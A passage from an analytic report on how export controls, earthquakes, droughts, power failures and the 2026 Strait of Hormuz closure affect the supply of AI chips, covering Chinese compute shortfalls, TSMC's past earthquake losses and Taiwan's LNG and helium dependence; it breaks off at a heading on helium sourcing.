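A company can still do useful work with that many chips, but training a leading model on them would probably take too long. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, reported using 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which would take about five months on 750 of those chips. If 750 chips each ran at 40% of an H100's full 16-bit speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years, and one a tenth that size about a year. Renting a few hundred chips in each of many places would help little, because training needs fast connections between chips and the rule counts linked data centres as one.

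The rule also requires a licence for most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for qualifying American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Most of the rule's effect was therefore still to come in early December 2026, but companies had begun to react. Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four of the five countries, and Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to press reports collected in Yam News' *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026). At late November's price of $9.52 an hour per chip, $150 million would rent about 1,800 B200s for a year, more than five times the threshold.

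### China's share of the world's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. That is about 1 million H100 equivalents, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned. Other estimates differ, mainly because they count different things.

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites older Epoch AI estimates that put China's share at about 15% and the United States' share at about 70%. The figures in the dashboard *US vs China* come from Epoch AI's list of large computing clusters in March 2025, which covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. The customs-based estimate of about 10% is based on where chips went, regardless of who owned them.

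| What the estimate counts | Date | China |
|---|---|---|
| Known large clusters | March 2025 | 110,000 H100 equivalents (US: 850,000) |
| Share of world compute, older estimate | 2025 | about 15% |
| Chips sent to the country, from customs data | since 2022 | about 10% |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies | end of 2025 | just over 5% |
| Chips rented from US cloud companies | end of 2025 | 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents |

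Rented chips are the largest unknown. The range in the last row comes from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, which starts from the 16 million H100 equivalents that large American cloud companies own and subtracts what American AI labs rent. The upper bound of 9 million is far too high to be realistic, because much of the remaining compute has other uses. Even the lower bound would raise the compute available to Chinese companies by about two-thirds. Cloud companies don't publish who rents their chips, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't enforce its policy without that information.

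Smuggling adds a smaller amount. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference would buy at most 130,000 H100s at $25,000 each. An opinion article, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in China at $10 billion, which would buy about 400,000 H100s at the same price.

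China's share of the world's compute has been falling, but the amount it owns has probably kept growing. The world's total tripled in 2025, so even if China's share had halved that year, its compute would have grown by 50%. Until late 2026, the effect of the controls was therefore more like a severe chronic shortage than a supply shock.

### Delayed models and scarce research compute

Chinese developers have said for years that they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its December 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American labs could devote huge amounts of compute to new research,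 while his team used most of its compute to serve customers.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to complete its training on Huawei chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's to run the model. The delay shows that a developer can't always replace one chip with another of similar speed, since the software and the connections between chips also must work for months without serious faults.

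The new rule prompted more specific warnings. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer to train, adding, "It sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the rule would affect its products in 2027 and that growth in cloud revenue could slow to between 30% and 45%. The most recent annual growth rate for AI and cloud together was 53%. Tencent had bought heavily before the rule. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that its capital spending in the third quarter was more than six times that of a year earlier and that it had gone from net cash to net debt in three months. Tencent has since left some of its prepaid compute contracts.

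Moonshot depends more on rented chips. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, about six months apart. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expected this interval to grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas compute (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027 instead of around January. Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3, according to a report in The Information (cited in Cornelißen, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026).

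Moonshot's estimate is the most direct evidence of how losing compute affects a developer's pace, but it is a forecast from unnamed sources. A longer interval between models also doesn't necessarily mean slower progress, because a model that takes twice as long may be a larger improvement. Lau's statement is less precise but more reliable, since he made it on the record to investors.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, also delayed its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release in November, but this delay is weaker evidence about chips. One of Reuters' sources attributed it partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The computing rule may push the release into 2027, but it took effect too late to explain most of the original delay. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese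 AI model rollouts* (2026) also lists DeepSeek among the companies affected by the two measures. Because the measures came so close together, their effects on the models of 2027 will be hard to separate.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The estimate compares when models from each country reached the same score on an index of many tests. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which would be only slightly more than that average.

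Other evidence suggests that the gap was small before the November rule. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese advances as a growing challenge to American policy. Kimi K3 had just appeared as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Axios report that American companies were using such models because they were cheaper and "just about as good" as American technology.

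*US vs China* cites a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford's AI Index, compared with between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. This comparison probably exaggerates how much the gap has closed. The recent figure appears to come from a ranking based on users' votes, and users asking ordinary questions may not notice differences that matter in long research or programming tasks.

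A seven-month gap is surprisingly short given the difference in compute. The United States has received about 72% of new AI compute since 2022 and China between 5% and 10%, a ratio of roughly ten to one. If research compute grows 3.8-fold a year, the trend Whitfill and colleagues use, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute has as much as the rival had 21 months earlier (ln 10 ÷ ln 3.8 = 1.7 years).

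The gap in ability would be shorter if the follower could use all the leader's methods. In that model, better methods multiply the effect of compute by another 3.6 each year, so effective compute grows almost 14-fold a year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be about 11 months behind.

| Chinese compute as a share of American | Months behind in compute | Months behind in ability, with equal methods |
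|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 21 | 11 |
| One-fifth | 14 | 7 |

The second row matches Epoch AI's average, and rented and smuggled chips could well have raised the ratio to one-fifth. The match is partly luck, because all these numbers are rough and national totals may not reflect the compute of the leading labs. But it suggests that the gap is short because Chinese developers have used more compute than they own and have learned most of the leaders' methods without repeating all their experiments.

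Export controls caused an even smaller part of the gap. American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones without controls, because they have more revenue and easier access to capital. Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips, so the seven months are closer to an upper limit on the average delay from the controls than to an estimate of it. That limit applies only to the gap between the countries, because the controls could have slowed both if competition from Chinese labs with more chips would have pushed American labs to move faster.

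### Efficiency and distillation

DeepSeek made good use of its limited chips. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using them all would. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process, and wrote code to work around the slow connections between its H800 chips. The company put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

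Other companies also report efficiency gains. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. Lau said Tencent's computing efficiency was rising quickly every year, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). Scarcity gives developers a strong reason to look for such savings. But American labs can adopt any method a Chinese company publishes, and then both get more from their chips while the ratio of their effective computing power stays the same.

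Distillation reduces the gap more directly. A stronger model's answers carry some of what was learned through expensive training and earlier experiments, so a student model trained on those answers needs less compute to learn the same skill. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, 2026). Anthropic said in September 2026 that nearly 200 million conversations with Claude appeared to come from distillation campaigns and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among the companies involved.

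Anthropic has an interest in this account because it competes with these companies and has called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Moonshot denied in July that K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own design. But *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has since turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, which suggests that Moonshot still finds distillation valuable.

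### What Chinese factories can supply

Domestic chips already help Chinese companies run their models. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said the company's cloud business could serve customers with a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Training is harder to move to domestic chips. Wu said Alibaba's own chips could already support training of very large models, but he did not expect their production to increase substantially until 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list its chip division on the stock exchange, so it has a reason to present the chips favourably.

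Huawei designs the leading Chinese accelerators, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes their logic dies. SMIC has no EUV machines because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell them to China. It makes 7 nm chips by repeated exposure on older machines, which adds steps where defects can occur. Huawei also obtained more than 2 million logic dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. With these dies and memory from Samsung, Huawei could build far more accelerators than Chinese factories alone could have supported.

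Those stocks will run out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory the share could fall to around 1% by 2028. The forecast implies that CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, would supply too little HBM to replace what Samsung and others used to sell. Huawei's output could still grow over that period. If Nvidia's output rises 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's would grow by about 25% a year even as its share fell from 4% to 1%. Chinese developers limited to Huawei's chips would then be in a similar position to developers elsewhere after a shock that stopped new fabs but left existing ones running.

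### Comparison with a worldwide shock

Given a few weeks' notice, Chinese buyers stockpiled memory. They moved customer service workloads to weaker chips, kept their best ones for training and looked for more efficient methods. Companies elsewhere would probably do the same in a shortage, and their research would probably suffer before their existing products did. Stockpiles and installed chips delay the damage. The memory Samsung shipped in December 2024 could go into accelerators long after sales had stopped, so a forecaster who looked only at the first year of a worldwide shock could easily underestimate the damage.

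The length of the gap is a much less useful guide to the effect of a worldwide shock. It measures how far Chinese developers are behind leaders who kept advancing with abundant chips. Chinese developers could copy the leaders' methods, distil their models and see from each American advance what was possible. In a worldwide shock, the leaders would be short of chips too, and they would have nobody ahead of them to learn from. Chinese models might even catch up while progress slowed everywhere, in which case the gap would shrink while the amount of lost progress grew.

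Export controls also move chips between buyers, whereas a halt in production removes them from the market. After the November rule, data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, The Business Times reports. The hourly rent for a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell 7% within a month, from $7.72 to $7.19. If TSMC lost a large part of its output, no region would have spare chips to offer.

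The November rule is harsher than a production halt in one respect, because Moonshot could lose chips it already uses, while a halt in Taiwan would leave every installed chip running. If Moonshot does lose its overseas compute, the date and quality of Kimi K4 will show how a developer copes with a sudden loss. The result would be hard to apply to the whole world, because Moonshot has reportedly rented more compute in Europe and plans to negotiate for Chinese chips.

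## Earthquakes, drought and power failures in Taiwan

Earthquakes have stopped machines at TSMC's fabs several times since 1999. The company usually lost a few days' output, and about two weeks' in the worst case. AI developers would barely notice a loss of that size. But those earthquakes were moderate or far from the fabs. A strong one beneath the Tainan science park, where nearly all the dies for today's accelerators are made, could close fabs for months.

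### How shaking and power cuts ruin wafers

Shaking rarely damages a fab's structure, but it can easily damage the machines and wafers inside. An earthquake's magnitude measures its size at the source, while its intensity measures the shaking at a particular place, on a scale that runs up to 7 in Taiwan. According to *Taiwan 403 Earthquake* (Lee, 2024), a paper from the insurance broker Lockton, intensities as low as 3 or 4 can make machines shut down automatically. Engineers then have to inspect and recalibrate them. After the April 2024 earthquake, EUV machines at some sites stood idle for 8 to 15 hours.

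The most fragile machines are vertical diffusion furnaces, which heat stacks of wafers inside quartz tubes and can be over three metres tall. At some plants, the 2024 earthquake damaged quartz parts in more than 60% of the furnaces. Thousands of wafers fell out of their racks and broke.

Like an earthquake, a power cut stops chipmaking machines, along with the pumps that maintain vacuums and the fans that keep dust out of the air. An industry standard requires machines to keep running for a fifth of a second at half the normal voltage, but a longer dip can stop them. In June 2019 a 13-minute power cut in the Japanese city of Yokkaichi disrupted a large memory-chip plant for about a month.

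A wafer spends months in the fab, so an accident may not disrupt deliveries to customers until long afterward. If TSMC scraps a wafer on its 50th day and immediately starts another, the replacement will be 50 days late unless the fab rushes it ahead of other work. Hidden damage takes even longer to find. 권 and 황 (2026), in *TSMC 日 구마모토 강진 여파…삼성·SK 공급망도 촉각*, note that checking yields takes considerable time for the same reason.

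### What the protections can do

Few foundries had bolted their machines to the floor when an earthquake hit Taiwan in 1999, according to Semiconductor Digest, but most have done so since. Almost all fabs also have sensors that can shut off hazardous gases and chemicals. Some plants use dampers, which absorb movement like a car's shock absorbers, and engineers have developed sliding platforms that isolate furnaces from the floor. Lee says such measures reduce the effect of an earthquake by one or two levels of intensity.

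Lee estimates that a machine starts to slide when the floor accelerates at about 0.20 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. In the April 2024 earthquake, the ground at the science parks reached only 0.07 to 0.1 g, and most cleanroom floors stayed below 0.15 g. But one cleanroom floor with blocked expansion joints reached almost 0.4 g, while those nearby stayed below 0.15 g. The shaking there broke wafers, furnaces and the machines that implant ions in silicon. A fab that has almost no damage at 0.1 g may therefore be badly damaged at 0.4 g.

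Backup generators protect people and equipment but can't keep a fab producing. TSMC (1999) said standby power had let it shut down its machines in an orderly way, but that it needed full power to resume production.

### Earthquakes since 1999

The table gives TSMC's own figures where the company has published them. Distances are approximate and are measured from the epicentre to the science park where TSMC's fabs were most affected. One US dollar was worth about NT$32 for most of the period.

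| Earthquake | Magnitude | Distance | Recovery | Wafers | Cost to TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1999, Jiji | 7.3 | 105 km (Hsinchu) | 90% of machines ready after a week | 28,000 scrapped | NT$2.8 billion in revenue |
| February 2016, Meinong | 6.4 | 35 km (Tainan) | some deliveries 10 to 50 days late | about 100,000 delayed | about NT$4.5 billion in gross profit |
| April 2024, Hualien | 7.2 | 130 km (Hsinchu) | all machines within three days | no figure published | about NT$3 billion after insurance |
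| January 2025, Chiayi | 6.4 | 35 km (Tainan) | newest fab within two days | about 60,000 damaged, according to press reports | NT$5.3 billion after insurance |
| December 2025, off Yilan | 7.0 | 110 km (Hsinchu) | near full output expected in about two days | no figure published | no figure published |

After the 1999 earthquake, the main problem was electricity. TSMC's buildings in Hsinchu withstood the earthquake, but full power returned only on the fifth day. TSMC (1999) expected to be processing wafers at 80% of the normal rate by the end of September, ten days after the earthquake. It lost revenue equal to about two weeks of its sales that year. Its neighbour UMC lost a quarter of its September revenue and an eighth of its October revenue (UMC, 1999), or about 11 days' worth in total.

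The 2016 earthquake was much smaller but much closer to the fabs. TSMC (2016) said on the same day that more than 95% of its machines could be back to normal within two to three days, and that it would lose no more than 1% of the quarter's shipments. Eleven days later, TSMC (2016) reported that the damage was worse than it had thought and that about 100,000 large wafers, roughly 4% of its quarterly capacity, would arrive a quarter late. First-day statements after an earthquake are therefore a poor guide to the final loss. The delayed wafers were less than four days' production for the whole company, but customers of one fab, 14A, waited up to 50 extra days.

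By 2024 TSMC was recovering faster. The company said in its *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that more than 70% of its machines were running again within ten hours of the April earthquake. It had no power cuts and no damage to its EUV machines, and it expected to make up most of the lost production by the end of June.

The earthquake of January 2025 released roughly a sixteenth of the energy of the 2024 one, going by their magnitudes, but it cost TSMC more, partly because its epicentre was close to the advanced fabs in Tainan. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expects Fab 18 Recovery by Jan. 23* (2025) cites supply-chain sources who put the damage at 25,000 to 30,000 wafers in TSMC's most advanced Tainan fab and more than 30,000 in an older one. TSMC made about 37,000 wafers a day at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected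 20,000 TSMC wafers*, so the damage equalled about a day and a half of production. For the advanced nodes alone, it was closer to three days. TSMC (2025) kept its forecast for the year unchanged.

The December 2025 earthquake was 73 kilometres deep and hardly shook the advanced fabs in the south. TrendForce's *7.0 Quake Hits* (2025) cites an estimate that chipmakers together lost tens of billions of Taiwan dollars. That looks too high, because the same article calls the damage less severe than in the April 2024 earthquake, which cost TSMC NT$3 billion.

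A stronger test came in Japan on 28 July 2026, when a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near TSMC's fab in Kumamoto at a depth of 10 kilometres. *Magnitude 7.1 quake strikes Japan's Kumamoto* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shaking at the fab reached "5 upper" on Japan's intensity scale. This usually means roughly 0.15 to 0.25 g, about the level at which Lee expects loose machines to slide. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Kumamoto fab back to normal after earthquake* (2026) reports that the fab was fully back to normal within a week. The quick recovery is encouraging evidence about modern fabs, but the Kumamoto plant makes older kinds of chips that don't need EUV machines, and the shaking there was weaker than in the worst-hit towns, which recorded an intensity of 7.

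TSMC would now find it harder to make up lost production. In early 2024 Taiwan's older production lines were running at 50% to 80% of capacity, so chipmakers could catch up quickly. The 3 nm lines are now full, so losing three days' output would probably leave accelerator makers about three days behind until TSMC adds capacity.

### Drought and blackouts

No typhoon made landfall in Taiwan in 2020, and by the spring of 2021 several reservoirs were almost empty. Fabs need large amounts of very pure water to rinse wafers. The government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland and told large factories in the driest areas to cut their water use by up to 15%. TSMC recycled more water, brought some in by truck and kept its fabs running until heavy rain came around the end of May. Trucks could not have replaced the normal supply, because TSMC was using well over 150,000 tonnes a day,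 which would fill a 20-tonne truck more than 7,500 times.

A speaker in an interview transcript on SayIt says that the drought could have stopped chip production if Taiwan had managed its irrigation badly, and that this could have delayed AI by two years or more. A stoppage is plausible, but two years seems far too long, because a drought leaves the machines intact and a three-month halt would put the stock of AI chips only about three months behind. The government also showed in 2021 that it would cut off water to farmers before chipmakers.

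Taiwan's large blackouts have done little harm to TSMC. In August 2017 operators accidentally cut the gas supply to the Datan power station, and more than 6 million households lost power. In March 2022 a fault at the Hsinta power station left over 5 million without electricity. Both blackouts ended within a day, and TSMC reported no serious loss from either. A smaller accident in April 2021 was more disruptive. Construction workers cut an underground cable in Tainan, and part of TSMC's Fab 14 lost grid power for several hours. Press estimates of the damage were as high as about NT$1 billion. None of these failures lasted long enough to show what would happen if the grid ran short of fuel for weeks.

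### Recoveries that took months

One bad batch of material can cost TSMC more than an earthquake. In January 2019, a faulty batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer, reduced its revenue for the quarter by about $550 million, or about a week's sales.

Other chipmakers have had much longer interruptions. In February 2021 a severe freeze in Texas forced Austin's power company to cut electricity to the city's fabs for several days. Samsung needed about six weeks to return to near-normal production and lost 71,000 wafers. NXP lost about a month's production at its plants there, and Infineon did not expect to regain its previous output until June.

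These recoveries were much slower than those in Hsinchu in 1999, although the power was off for a similar time. Some of the Austin plants lost supplies such as water and gas as well as power. Modern fabs also have more machines to restart and more process steps to check, so recovery from a long power cut today may take longer than it did in 1999.

In March 2021 a fire burned about 600 square metres, or around 5%, of the cleanroom floor at a Renesas fab in Naka, Japan. Renesas restarted production after four weeks but needed just over three months to reach its old output. It had to replace damaged machines and clean soot from a much larger area than the fire had burned.

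The same plant had been through the great earthquake of 2011, which is a better guide to the effects of strong shaking than any of the Taiwanese cases. Renesas restarted production after almost three months, and supply returned to its previous level only around September, about six months after the earthquake. Customers and suppliers sent up to 2,500 people a day to help. If an earthquake damaged several of Taiwan's science parks, TSMC would have to divide such help among many buildings.

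### A strong earthquake near the fabs

Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan all have active faults nearby. *The Impact of Earthquakes on Businesses* (Lin, 2024), a student project with the insurance broker Aon, estimates what businesses would lose if three of these faults ruptured.

| Fault | Nearest major science park | Modelled loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hsincheng (magnitude 6.7) | Hsinchu | NT$191 billion |
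| Tuntzuchiao | Taichung | NT$68.4 billion |
| Hsinhua | Tainan | NT$8.4 billion |

The 2024 earthquake caused losses of about NT$20 billion. Lin reports a 1% chance that losses will exceed NT$150 billion in the following year. If that chance stays the same each year, the chance over a decade is about 10%.

The model is a rough guide. It underestimated the NT$13.9 billion loss from the 2016 earthquake by about NT$4.8 billion. Its figure for the Hsinhua fault looks too low, because it is smaller than the loss from the 2016 earthquake, which was centred farther from the Tainan park. Insurance losses are also a poor measure of the risk to AI, because accelerators depend far more on Tainan than on Hsinchu. In 2022 Taiwan's weather bureau said that three or four high-risk faults lay beneath Chiayi and Tainan, but it declined to give details for fear of causing panic (Chen and Liu 2022, *High-risk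 faults lie beneath Chianan*).

A fab that survives an earthquake may still have no power or water. *Post-Earthquake Status of Lifeline Infrastructure Based on Interdependency Effects in Science Park* (Hsu, Ke and colleagues, 2020) simulates a magnitude 6.8 earthquake on the Hsincheng fault. The researchers used ground motion on a grid of 500-metre squares to estimate the damage to each facility, then traced which other facilities depended on it. In the simulation, three substations suffered extensive damage, including one that the researchers consider a high risk for the science park's power supply. Another 12 substations, eight water treatment plants and 37 pumping stations suffered moderate damage. The study gives no repair times. A utility can often route power around a damaged substation, but a new high-voltage transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

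One earthquake can easily stop several sites for a few hours. In April 2024 TrendForce reported an intensity of 5 in Hsinchu, Longtan and Zhunan and 4 in the central and southern science parks, enough to trigger shutdowns along the whole west coast. Serious damage at several sites is possible but less likely, because shaking weakens with distance. In 1999 a fault broke along about 100 kilometres, more than the distance between Hsinchu and Taichung. In 1935 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 between those two cities broke more than one fault and killed over 3,000 people. *Seismic Models for the Taiwan Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Assessment* describes a newer method that accounts for faults breaking together and therefore predicts larger earthquakes than traditional models do.

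Hsinchu and Tainan are about 200 kilometres apart, so a single earthquake would probably not wreck the fabs in both, but it could cut power to both by damaging the grid between them. In 1999 an earthquake damaged the grid in central Taiwan and blacked out Hsinchu, over 100 kilometres from the epicentre. It also damaged the port of Taichung, where repairs cost an estimated $150 million, according to RMS (2024), a company that models disaster losses.

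### From lost days to lost months

An earthquake like those since 1999 would probably reduce TSMC's output by the equivalent of two days to two weeks of production and delay some orders by up to two months. Even two weeks without new AI chips would leave the installed stock less than 4% smaller than planned. Experience in Texas and Japan suggests that a fab that is badly damaged or loses power for several days would stop production for one to six months. If that happened to the Tainan complex, most of the world's supply of new accelerators would stop for as long, apart from chips already in packaging and those made in Arizona.

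Past earthquakes reveal little about how likely this is. No earthquake has closed a TSMC fab for a month in the 27 years since 1999. If the chance of such a closure were *p* each year, the chance of 27 years without one would be

(1 − *p*)²⁷.

This probability is 76% if *p* is 1%, and about 5% if *p* is 10.5%. The quiet years are therefore consistent with an annual risk of 1%, and they don't firmly rule out a risk of 10%.

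No fab in Taiwan with dozens of EUV machines has gone through very strong shaking, so past earthquakes there don't show how long such a fab would need to recover. TSMC could replace broken quartz tubes from stock or within weeks, but replacing 30 EUV machines would take almost half of what ASML planned to build in 2026.

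## Fuel and helium imports: the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

A distant war can cut off supplies that Taiwan's fabs need. At the end of February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) had passed through it. Qatar exports its LNG and helium through the strait, and in 2025 it supplied a third of Taiwan's LNG and almost nine-tenths of its helium, which fabs use for cooling.

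In early December the strait was still almost closed, yet TSMC had just reported record earnings. Taiwan had found other suppliers of natural gas and helium, at a high price. The closure is therefore good evidence that chipmaking can survive the loss of one very large supplier, but much weaker evidence that it could survive the loss of all of them, because ships could still reach Taiwan.

### Why fabs need helium and steady power

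Fabs use helium to cool wafers, which many chipmaking machines heat in a near-vacuum, for example during etching. The wafer lies on a cooled plate, but the two touch only at scattered points, and a vacuum carries almost no heat between them. The machine therefore feeds a little helium, which conducts heat about six times as well as air, into the gap. Without it, parts of the wafer would overheat, and the machine would etch the dies there unevenly. Fabs also use helium to find leaks, because its atoms slip through gaps that stop most other gases.

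No other gas works as well as helium for this. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better, but it burns and reacts with materials on the wafer. Neon is inert, but it conducts heat only a third as well and costs far more. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, says in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that users have to redesign their equipment to need less helium or switch to a different technology.

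Helium is also hard to store. Suppliers ship it as a liquid, which takes up far less room than the gas, but it stays liquid only below about −269 °C. Some heat leaks into even the best containers, so the liquid slowly boils and the pressure rises until, after about six weeks, the container has to release gas. A fab can therefore hold a few weeks' supply but not a year's. Long-term storage needs a sealed underground cavern or rock formation. The US government had one in Texas but completed its sale to the gas company Messer in 2024, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

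Fabs depend on fuel because they need uninterrupted electricity. A power company short of fuel often cuts off each district in turn for an hour or two. Most customers can tolerate this, but chip factories can't, as the long recovery from the brief power cut at Yokkaichi showed. TSMC alone uses 9% of Taiwan's electricity and may use 15% around 2030, according to *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

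### Dependence on Qatar

Some natural gas fields contain a little helium, and Qatar separates it when it liquefies the gas for export. If the liquefaction plants stop, helium production stops too. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium before the war, and its largest Asian customers depended on it much more heavily. South Korea, which makes most of the world's HBM, bought about 65% of its helium from Qatar.

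Taiwan's dependence was even greater. The table shows its suppliers in 2025, taken from *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (Simorre, 2026), a memo for the French research institute Ifri. A dash means that the country supplied none or is counted under "others".

| Supplier | Share of Taiwan's LNG | Share of Taiwan's helium |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 33.7% | 86% |
| Australia | 33.5% | – |
| United States | 9.9% | 4.3% |
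| Papua New Guinea | 7.9% | – |
| China | – | 5.2% |
| Russia | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Others | 13.2% | 0.8% |

Taiwan had come to rely more on Qatar. Four years earlier, Qatar accounted for only 46% of the island's rare-gas imports, which are mostly helium (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Each buyer had a good reason to choose Qatari helium, which was plentiful and cheap, but their combined choices left the industry dependent on one port.

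Taiwan generated 48% of its electricity from LNG in 2025. Qatar supplied a third of that gas, so Qatari LNG generated about 16% of the island's power, almost twice what TSMC uses.

### How long Taiwan's gas reserve lasts

Estimates of Taiwan's LNG reserve range from 8 to 12 days, partly because some give the legal minimum and others the amount in storage. The legal minimum was 8 days from 2022, rose to 11 in 2025 and will rise to 14 in 2027. CSIS puts the current reserve at 12 days. The same amount of gas runs out faster in summer, when air conditioning raises demand for electricity. A reserve that lasts 12 days in March would last 10 in summer if gas use were 20% higher.

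Those figures assume that no LNG arrives at all. In 2026 Taiwan lost about a third of its supply, so the reserve could have filled the gap for

12 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 35 days.

Tankers also take about two weeks to sail from Qatar to Taiwan, and those already past the strait kept arriving. Taiwan therefore had more than a month to find other cargoes before it needed to ration gas. It had lost only part of its gas supply, but media outlets warned in March that the island was days from disaster, as if it had lost all of it.

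Even without gas, Taiwan would still have some electricity. Coal generated 35% of its power in 2025 and renewables generated another 13%. Taiwan keeps about 40 days' supply of coal, and the Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, a public think tank in Taiwan, estimates that the island could hold out for more than 40 days without imports if it used all its stocks. Coal and renewables together produce about five times as much electricity as TSMC uses. The government could in principle keep the fabs running by cutting off other customers, but only if the grid stayed stable and TSMC's suppliers of chemicals and gases also had power.

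### Replacement cargoes and coal

CPC, the state-owned company that imports all of Taiwan's LNG, bought replacement cargoes from other countries, mainly the United States and Australia. Simorre reports that some of those ships had been heading for Japan or South Korea, and CPC reportedly arranged the diversions with buyers there. Both countries have good relations with Taiwan and need its chips. By early April the government said it had secured enough gas for April and May and was completing its purchases for June.

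Taiwan's needs were small enough for the world market to meet. Taiwan had been buying 7 to 8 million tonnes of LNG a year from Qatar, less than 2% of world LNG trade. But the International Energy Forum noted in *Qatar LNG won't return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say* (Gnana, 2026) that the market had lost almost a fifth of its supply and had little spare capacity to replace it. Taiwan got its gas largely by outbidding other buyers or negotiating with them, and not every importer could have done the same.

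Taiwan's economy ministry expected CPC to spend an extra $6.5 billion on gas and oil by June or July. CSIS gives a figure of $620 million, but this covers only the LNG that CPC bought at short notice in roughly the first two months. In April, CPC raised the price of gas for power stations by 42%. Taipower, the state electricity company, expected the increase to cost it about $315 million a month for the rest of the year. The government promised not to pass these costs on to consumers before the local elections in November, and planned to put $11 billion of new capital into CPC over four years.

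Taiwan could afford these losses for the sake of its chip industry, since $6.5 billion is about two weeks of TSMC's 2026 revenue. The two state companies are less able to absorb such losses for years. Simorre warns that the losses leave less money for gas storage and a stronger grid, which Taiwan would need in a worse crisis.

Coal helped a little. The government first said it would not need more coal power, then asked for a temporary increase at the Mailiao plant. It also kept two closed coal units at Hsinta in reserve, with a combined capacity of 2.1 gigawatts. Running all year at full power, they would generate

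2.1 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 18 terawatt-hours,

or about 6% of Taiwan's electricity. That is almost two-fifths of what Qatari gas used to supply.

Nuclear power could not help in 2026, because Taiwan had closed its last reactor in May 2025. Industry sources told Simorre that a restart would take several months to a year and a half, while CSIS expects the first reactor to restart no earlier than 2028.

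### Where chipmakers found helium

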